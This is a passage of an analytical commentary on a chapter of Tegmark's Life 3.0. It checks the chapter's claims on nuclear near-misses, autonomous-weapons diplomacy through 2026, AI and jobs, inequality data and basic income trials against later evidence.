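The second case is from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, US Navy ships cornered the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had heard nothing from Moscow for days and were close to carbon dioxide poisoning. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided to fire the torpedo. In Tegmark's account, three officers had to agree to the launch, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

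The story depends heavily on one crew member, Vadim Orlov, whose account is less clear-cut. Orlov recalled that Savitsky calmed down after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, and then decided to surface. (The chapter quotes a torpedo officer named Valentin Grigorievich, but those were Savitsky's first name and patronymic.) Tegmark asks what an AI-controlled submarine would have done. But the person who wanted to fire was also human, so the case supports requiring several people to agree at least as much as having a human in the loop.

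In the third case, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five, so he reported a false alarm without knowing that it was one. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket flames. The book dates this to 9 September 1983, but it happened on 26 September. Because of this error, the book also says that the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner "the previous week", when that had happened more than three weeks earlier, on 1 September.

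Petrov's case suits Tegmark's purpose best of the three. Protocol called for reporting an attack, and an AI that followed it would have done so. Petrov drew on knowledge of how wars start, which the warning system lacked.

These are good reasons to keep people in charge of warships and nuclear forces. They have little to do with the letter's main worry, which is cheap weapons in many hands, because a terrorist could keep a human in the loop and still murder people.

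### Objections and replies

Within days of the launch, Evan Ackerman, who writes about robots for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, argued against a ban. He thought no treaty could keep people from building armed robots because the technology was too cheap and easy to get. He favored making the robots ethical instead, since they might follow the rules of war more reliably than soldiers do. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied in the same magazine.

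Tegmark grants that machines with superhuman sensors and no fear of death might stay level-headed in battle and kill fewer civilians by accident. But he argues that a rule requiring every enemy robot to behave ethically would be no easier to enforce than a ban on autonomous weapons. He also finds it inconsistent to claim that the trained soldiers of civilised nations follow the rules of war so badly that robots would do better, while trusting dictators and terrorists never to use robots to break those rules.

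The consistency argument works against anyone who expects all users to program restraint into their weapons, but not against a general who claims only that their own army's robots would kill fewer civilians than its soldiers do. To answer the general, Tegmark has to return to the arms race and argue that others will copy the robots and remove the restraint.

The objection about enforcement is harder to answer. As Tegmark admits, there isn't much difference between a drone that delivers packages and one that delivers bombs. Bans on other weapons have also failed to stop cheating. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme. Tegmark replies that the bans on biological and chemical weapons were still worth having, because the stigma they created limited the weapons' use. Stigma probably works best on weapons that armies can do without, and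 many armies now want autonomy in their weapons. India, for example, told other governments in September 2026 to avoid stigmatising emerging technologies, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Tegmark argues that a leading military power has reason to support a ban on autonomous weapons. He draws on a 2016 dinner conversation with Henry Kissinger, who had been President Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger said he had persuaded Nixon to support a ban on biological weapons because the United States was already a superpower and had more to lose than to gain from a race with an uncertain outcome. Tegmark and Russell thought the same argument applied to autonomous weapons, since small rogue states and terrorists would gain the most from them.

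The argument shows that a superpower should prefer a ban that everyone keeps to a race, but not that it should stop first. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", as BTW Media reported after a summit in Spain in early 2026. Every country may prefer general restraint, but each fears being the only one to hold back. At that summit the United States and China declined to support even a non-binding statement on military AI. Kissinger's argument therefore depends on being able to check that rivals comply, which dual-use parts make difficult. The United States also had nuclear weapons to fall back on when it gave up biological ones. A slower, human-controlled drone would be a poor substitute for an autonomous one if speed decides a fight between drones, as Tegmark suggests.

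The word "offensive" is also hard to define. Tegmark would allow autonomous anti-aircraft guns and missile defences, but he asks whether a system still counts as defensive if its owner can easily move it into enemy territory. Diplomats working on a definition in 2026 chose not to base it on a weapon's purpose. In a United Nations transcript, the chair of the expert talks explained that what a system can do matters, whatever its designers intended. The ICRC (2026), the international Red Cross committee, proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. This would address the concerns about assassination and ethnic killing in the letter better than a ban on "offensive" weapons, and it would still allow missile defences.

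### What armies use now

Tegmark wrote in 2017 that, according to defence officials, every deployed weapon except land mines and the like had a human in the loop. That was doubtful even then, because the same passage says the US Navy's Phalanx gun automatically detects, tracks and attacks incoming missiles, as it has since the 1980s. The open question was about mobile weapons that hunt for people or vehicles.

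In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not make clear whether the drones had killed anyone in this mode.

In Ukraine the best-documented kind of autonomy covers only the last part of a drone's flight. A pilot picks a target on a screen, and software then steers the drone into it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this raised the hit rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Tegmark expected armies to take humans out of the loop to gain speed, but in Ukraine jamming has been at least as strong a reason.

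Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself, using a commercially available computer module. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but it had examined captured drones. Other accounts, from 2026, differ. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes battlefield robots in Ukraine as firmly under human control. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) mentions the use of "AI-assisted" weapons, a broad term, in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few instances, but not widely.

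The prediction of "years, not decades" was about right for the first use but too early for anything like mass deployment. Tegmark's prediction that small killer drones would cost little more than a smartphone also looks good. Ukraine's simplest attack drones cost around $500, and in 2025 the Pentagon paid about $50 million for 33,000 AI guidance kits for Ukraine, or roughly $1,500 each. But drones at these prices finish an attack that a pilot has begun, while Tegmark's example was a drone that is given a photo and an address and then finds and kills the target on its own.

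The prediction about terrorists and warlords has the least support so far. Armed groups in several wars use drones, but if even armies have not widely adopted fully autonomous ones, few are for sale on the black market.

The major powers have pushed ahead with autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not rule out such weapons. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers. In September 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes him and says that both the United States and China are abandoning initiatives meant to prevent the worst outcomes.

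Tegmark wrongly guessed that military spending on AI might soon overtake civilian spending. He noted that the Pentagon had requested $12–15 billion for AI-related projects for 2017, while civilian commitments the year before were just over $1 billion. American technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, far more than any military.

### From the letter to the United Nations

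Governments have discussed a ban mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states. The treaty suits the subject because one of its protocols is the ban on blinding lasers, which the letter cites as a precedent. But its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Expert meetings began in 2014 and a formal group followed in 2016. Kahn (2021) reported in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* that an attempt to move towards a ban failed in 2021, with the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among those opposed. Two years later the members told the group to draft the "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty.

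No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where votes on autonomous weapons have been lopsided. In November 2025 one of its committees approved a resolution on them by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The next year's resolution got 163 votes. The 2025 text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), lists some of the dangers in the open letter, including an arms race and the spread of the weapons to non-state actors. But Assembly resolutions are not binding, and this one only called on the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiations", so states could vote for it without supporting a ban.

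The expert group adopted its text by consensus in early September 2026. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. The description seems to exclude weapons that attack only a target, or a particular group of targets, that people have picked. If so, it would not cover most of the guided drones in Ukraine, but it would cover a drone that chooses its own targets within a category such as "tanks".

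Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, the design and development of the weapons, or their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Engineers would need to check something close to those last four properties before trusting such a system.

Nobody at the talks opposed human control as such. Russia called it important but wanted each state to decide its form. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions, since it held that existing humanitarian law already applies. It also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war, which is the objection Tegmark tried to answer. The United States praised the new text and asked for several more years of expert work on how existing law applies. Turkey added that human control need not be direct and constant at every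 phase of a weapon's use. Because "meaningful human control" can be read in so many ways, a treaty could require it and change very little.

Estimates of how many states want binding rules vary. The Straits Times puts the number at about 100. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots counts 130, with only about a dozen against. By September 2026, 76 states had called for negotiations to begin, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the membership.

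A majority could not decide the outcome of the CCW's review conference in Geneva that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on new rules. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but news reports agree on the outcome. On 21 November the conference gave the experts until 2028 to elaborate an instrument and left its legal force undecided.

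The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". Tegmark angrily complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". ABC News noted that Russia and the United States both want fewer restrictions on developing these weapons. Kissinger's argument implies that a superpower would want the opposite.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a ban will have to pursue it outside the CCW. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is a precedent. Most countries have joined it, but not the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might create the stigma that Tegmark hopes for. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A treaty without the major powers would also not stop the arms race between them, which the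 letter was meant to prevent.

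## Jobs, wages and income without work

The chapter's last question is how to automate without leaving people short of income or purpose. Tegmark starts with a vision from Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who was then his colleague at MIT. Citizens of ancient Athens had time for politics and art because slaves did much of the work. In Brynjolfsson's "Digital Athens", robots replace the slaves and everyone can live like a citizen. But Brynjolfsson told the Puerto Rico conference that no economic law guarantees most people a share of the gains.

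### Who gains from digital technology

Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, also of MIT, think technology is the main cause of American inequality. People on the political left often blame globalisation and tax cuts for the rich instead. Tegmark reports three ways in which the two say technology increases inequality.

New technology replaces simple jobs with ones that need more skill, which benefits more educated workers. According to the chapter, pay since the mid-1970s has risen about 25% for Americans with graduate degrees and fallen 30% for the average high-school dropout.

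Digital technology also favours owners over workers. A company can sell another copy of a digital product at almost no cost and without hiring anyone, so most of the revenue goes to investors. Google, Apple and Facebook had about the same combined revenue in 2014 as Detroit's three big carmakers had in 1990, but with a ninth of the employees and thirty times the stock-market value.

Cheap copying also favours superstars. Few people will pay for the tenth-best tax software, so the maker of the best program takes most of the market. J. K. Rowling got much richer than Shakespeare because her stories could reach billions of people as books, films and games.

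Tegmark's chart of American incomes shows rich and poor gaining together until the 1970s. After that, most of the growth went to the top 1%, and the bottom 90% gained close to nothing. The average net worth of the bottom 90% of households was about $85,000 in 2012, the same as 25 years earlier, while that of the top 1% had more than doubled to $14 million.

The income figures come from research by Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and their co-authors, which the government economists Auten and Splinter have since challenged. Brookings' *Measuring income inequality* compares the two groups' estimates of the top 1%'s share of income after taxes and government transfers in 1960 and 2019. Piketty, Saez and Gabriel Zucman find that it rose from 9% to 15%, while Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, find that it rose from 8% to 9%.

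Both teams try to divide up the whole national income, but only about 60% of it appears on tax returns. The rest includes employer health insurance, profits that companies retain, and income that people hide from the tax authorities. Suppose the top 1% receive 20% of the income on tax returns. Their share of the total is 20% if they also receive 20% of the missing income, but 14% if they receive only 5% of it. Researchers therefore have to assume who gets the missing income, and those assumptions can determine the result.

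Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2023), in *Comment on Auten and Splinter (2023)*, objected that their critics, Auten and Splinter, had to assume that unobserved income had become much more equal while observed income became much less equal. In a later reply, Piketty and colleagues (2024) said that Auten and Splinter had assigned untaxed partnership income to sole proprietors, who are much less rich than partners. Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on “Income Inequality in the United States”*, attribute the largest part of the disagreement to tax evasion, about two-thirds of which even random audits miss. Clarke and Kopczuk (2025), in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality*, do not side with either group. Wojciech Kopczuk told The Economist that the rival papers now give "(wide) bounds for where the truth might be".

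Tegmark's "close to nothing" is at the pessimistic end of an unresolved dispute. According to Auten and Splinter, the real incomes of the bottom half rose by more than a third before tax between 1979 and 2019, and by two-thirds after tax. Yet even they find that the top 1%'s share before tax rose by 4.4 percentage points, which leaves a rise in inequality for Brynjolfsson and McAfee to explain. The after-tax share rose by only 1.4 points, largely because transfers grew and taxes became more progressive. If that is right, redistribution has already offset much of the rise, which is encouraging for Tegmark's own remedy.

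### Horses and people

Job optimists expect better jobs to replace those machines take, as has happened since the Industrial Revolution. Job pessimists reply that the market wage for a task is the cost of the cheapest way to do it. When machines took over physical work, people moved to jobs that used their minds. If machines can do mental work too, including creative work, wages could fall below the cost of living.

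Tegmark illustrates the pessimists' case with horses, an idea he takes from the economist Gregory Clark. In 1900 an optimistic horse could have pointed out that horses had more and better jobs than ever, even after the arrival of steam engines and trains. After the car arrived, the number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

The comparison with horses is a good reply to anyone who thinks the past guarantees new jobs, but it's weaker as a forecast. Horses could offer little except muscle, and they could not retrain. People also create demand as customers, and they sometimes want a human to do the job. Fans still watch human chess players, for example, although computers have been better since the 1990s. The fall in the horse population is also misleading, because it happened when owners stopped breeding horses, and nobody decides in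 that way how many people there should be. Most importantly, people can own machines and vote for taxes on them.

Despite these objections, the analogy with horses still shows that workers can remain useful and yet earn too little to live on. Economists often point out that people would have a comparative advantage in something even if machines were better at everything, because machine time spent on one task is not available for another. But comparative advantage guarantees only that some work is worth giving to people, and the pay could be very low. A horse in 1930 could still pull a cart, but its work was worth less than its upkeep.

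Tegmark thinks the optimists might be right in the short term and the pessimists in the long term, if AI progress continues unabated. This view is sensible but hard to test, because he gives no dates and almost any employment figures would fit it.

Tegmark also finds some comfort in the number of horses, which had more than tripled since 1960 because people kept them for fun and companionship. But most people would want more security than a pet has, and the recovery had already reversed. The horse industry's own estimates fell from 9.2 million in 2005 to 7.2 million in 2017.

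### Old occupations, new titles

Tegmark sides with the pessimists against the common optimistic claim that many future jobs are ones nobody has thought of yet. He sorts the 149 million Americans who had jobs in 2015 into the 535 categories of the Bureau of Labor Statistics and ranks the categories by size. Most people work in occupations that existed a century ago, and the largest occupation created by computer technology, software developer, ranks 21st with less than 1% of jobs.

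Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, reach the apparently opposite conclusion that about 60% of Americans in 2018 worked under job titles that had appeared since 1940. The difference comes from the size of the categories, not the starting dates, since Tegmark's longer period should leave room for more new work. Published statistics have several hundred occupations, but the index that Census Bureau staff use to classify what people write on their forms has about 35,000 occupational titles. Fingernail technician entered the index in 2000, under "miscellaneous personal appearance workers". Artificial intelligence specialist was added the same year, and sommelier in 2010.

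Suppose a broad occupation has 100,000 workers and 50 job titles, 30 of them new since 1940. Under Tegmark's method, if people already did that general kind of work a century ago, the occupation is old and none of its workers count as doing new work. The census does not record how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues multiply the occupation's employment by the share of its titles that are new, which gives 60,000 people in new work.

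This multiplication gives only a rough estimate. It would overstate new work if new titles tend to have fewer workers than old ones. But the bureau rarely deletes obsolete titles, which makes the share of new ones look smaller. Autor and colleagues also tried to leave out old jobs with new names. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" because "software developer" was already listed.

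Narrow job categories are more useful than broad ones in the debate about jobs, because a displaced worker needs only some work that people will pay for, and a new speciality within an old trade can provide it. The prediction that most of today's jobs would be new, which Tegmark calls an "epic failure", was right at the level of job titles.

The same research also partly supports the pessimists. Autor and colleagues find that automation has probably reduced demand for workers more since 1980 than it did before, while technologies that create demand for workers have not strengthened to match. For people without a college education, new work has moved from middle-paid factory and office jobs to low-paid services. The data end in 2018, so they don't cover the effects of today's chatbots.

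### The safe bets

Tegmark advises young people to choose work that machines are bad at. He suggests asking whether a job requires social intelligence, whether it involves creativity, and whether its environment is unpredictable. His "relatively safe bets" include teacher, nurse, dentist, programmer, lawyer, artist and hairdresser. The jobs he considers in danger include telemarketer, cashier, line cook and driver.

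The questions have held up better than the list of jobs. A nurse or a hairdresser can answer yes to at least two of them. Programming can be creative, but much of it is writing text that a computer can test, and programmers don't have to cope with physical surroundings. AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on one software benchmark in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) puts computing among the occupations most exposed to AI, and education also scores high on some measures. A job is exposed if AI could help with or take over many of its tasks, so exposure alone can't be used to predict whether the job will disappear.

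Creativity has turned out to give workers little protection from automation. The chapter warned would-be writers and film-makers about competition from other people, but said that machines would not seriously compete with them "anytime soon". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one study found that writers' monthly earnings on an online freelance platform fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release.

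The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three-fifths. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no such gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work.

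Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It persists when they exclude technology firms or control for interest rates and remote work. But when they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 and is only marginally significant. They note that something else could be hurting graduate jobs, or that AI could be hurting them because it is good at what colleges teach. The gap is also smaller in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, an objection that *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises.

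Other studies have found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, ruling out average changes of more than about 2%. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods of new technology, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT was released. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

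These results can be reconciled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no widespread job losses, since workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of their sample. A graduate whom a software company turns down may take another job, which widens the gap in exposed occupations without raising unemployment. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) also finds no fall in total payroll up to early 2026, but notes that a slow-spreading effect would look the same as no effect at this stage. If there is an effect, it should appear first in the hiring of newcomers to exposed jobs.

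So far the evidence fits the short-term half of Tegmark's forecast, with a probable exception for beginners in some of the jobs he recommended. It does not yet fit the more dramatic predictions. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (cited in an earlier version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025).

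American undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026 and by 18% over two years, Business Standard reported that October, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. The fall is evidence of what students expect, and they may be wrong, but it also shows how quickly career advice can go out of date. Someone who followed Tegmark's list into a computing degree in 2020 would have graduated in 2024, when the job market for beginners was shrinking.

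The chapter also suggests which roles to choose within a field, such as the lawyer who counsels clients rather than the paralegal who reviews documents, or the fund manager rather than the "quant" who runs the algorithms. The payroll data support the general idea, because experienced workers have done well where the job depends on knowledge that comes from practice. But people usually get that practice by doing junior work first, so if firms stop hiring juniors, advice to be senior isn't much use to a 22-year-old.

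### The radiologist who reads images

In medicine, Tegmark warned against being the radiologist who analyses scans and "gets replaced by IBM's Watson". Watson was a poor example, and IBM sold most of its health-data business in 2022, but Tegmark was right that AI could take over some of the work of analysing scans. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI. The AI group had no more false alarms than the other group, and earlier results from the trial showed that using AI cut the work of reading the images by 44%.

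Radiologists are in demand. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, and that the average radiologist earned about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Reading scans takes up only part of a radiologist's day, and when reading gets faster and cheaper, doctors order more scans. Rules on liability and insurance also tend to keep a person responsible for the result.

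A student who avoided radiology because of this advice would have missed a very good decade for radiologists. The advice might still prove right, since demand for scans can't grow forever and AI that reads them on its own would reduce the need for radiologists. But radiology's record so far shows that a list of tasks machines can do is a poor guide to which jobs will shrink. Driving may be another example, since most of the driving jobs that Tegmark expected to go "soon" still exist, even though driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.

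### Paying people who don't work

If the pessimists are right about jobs, the problem becomes how to distribute wealth. Tegmark argues that machines able to produce everything at minimal cost would create enough wealth for "relatively modest taxes" to support everyone. The simplest way to share it is a basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to every person.

The taxes would be more modest if the economy grew. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, a tenth of today's economy, and few people could live well on it. In an economy five times as large, the same payment would take 2%. Tegmark doesn't address how a government would raise the money in a country with little paid work. Most federal revenue now comes from taxes on wages, so the government would have to tax the owners of machines, who can move their profits abroad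 more easily than workers can move their wages. Tegmark concedes that wealth may not be shared even if it could be.

The chapter mentions a basic income experiment in Finland. Kela, the country's social insurance agency, chose 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 at random and paid them €560 a month during 2017 and 2018, whether or not they found work. Taking part was compulsory, so volunteers could not skew the sample. The payment was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit after tax, so the trial mostly tested removing the benefit's conditions rather than giving people more money.

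In the trial's second year, recipients worked 78 days on average, six more than the control group. The government tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefits at the start of 2018, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the basic income. Recipients also reported less stress and greater life satisfaction (7.3 out of 10, against 6.8), but fewer than a third of them answered the survey.

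The American trial was more generous. OpenResearch, a non-profit with funding from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recruited 3,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. It gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years, and gave the others, the control group, $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the employment results in 2024. Recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to work than the control group, and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their incomes, excluding the payments, were about $1,500 a year lower. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not end up in better jobs. Their stress and mental health improved, but the improvement faded after the first year.

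These findings are useful for understanding payments to people who can get jobs, but much less so for a world where most people can't. The trials measured how many people choose to work less when they have extra cash, while the pessimists worry that employers won't want them. (Tegmark makes the related point that it hardly matters whether welfare discourages work if there is no work.) Recipients also knew that the money would stop, which gave them a good reason to keep a job. And they were too small a part of the population for the payments to noticeably change rents, wages, taxes or what their neighbours thought of people without jobs.

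Alaska comes closer in one respect, because it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no overall fall in employment there, but the dividend is usually only one or two thousand dollars.

Tegmark's other main proposal is free or subsidised public services, which reduce the cost of living and provide jobs. Even if machines were better at everything, governments could pay people to look after children and the elderly. This seems more promising than basic income for anyone who wants work as well as money. It would work best where people prefer a human carer, since otherwise the job could start to feel like charity. The chapter also points out that technology makes some things free, such as encyclopedias and video calls, but people still need money for rent.

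Tegmark asks whether, in the nearer future, people should alternate between a few years of work and a year of study. McAfee recommends spending on research, education and infrastructure, making migration easier and giving entrepreneurs more support. Retraining can work when it leads to a known job. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that train people for a particular industry, and found earnings gains of more than 10%. Such gains are harder to repeat when nobody knows which jobs will be safe in five years.

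### Purpose without jobs

Tegmark argues that money alone would not be enough, because some jobs also give people friends, self-respect and a sense that others need them. But people can find all of these elsewhere, in families, sports, clubs or religious groups. He thinks a society willing to spend part of its wealth from AI on such activities could make everyone at least as happy as they would be in their dream job.

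The chapter's best evidence is a 2012 review of how life events affect well-being, by Maike Luhmann and colleagues. Unemployment tended to do lasting harm, while retirement had mixed effects. Neither group has a job, so not having one can't explain all the harm. Retired people usually have an income and a respectable reason for not working, and Tegmark's plan would try to give everyone both. But retired people also have a career to look back on, and a 20-year-old who has never had a job might feel quite different.

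Life without work went worse in Marienthal, an Austrian village the chapter doesn't mention, after its textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that about three-quarters of the families had nobody in regular work. The villagers had plenty of time for the activities on Tegmark's list, but they borrowed only about half as many library books as before, and many dropped out of clubs. They were also poor, and their benefits were running out, so they might have done better on a decent income. The cash trials can't show whether they would have, because the recipients lived in places where most adults still had jobs.
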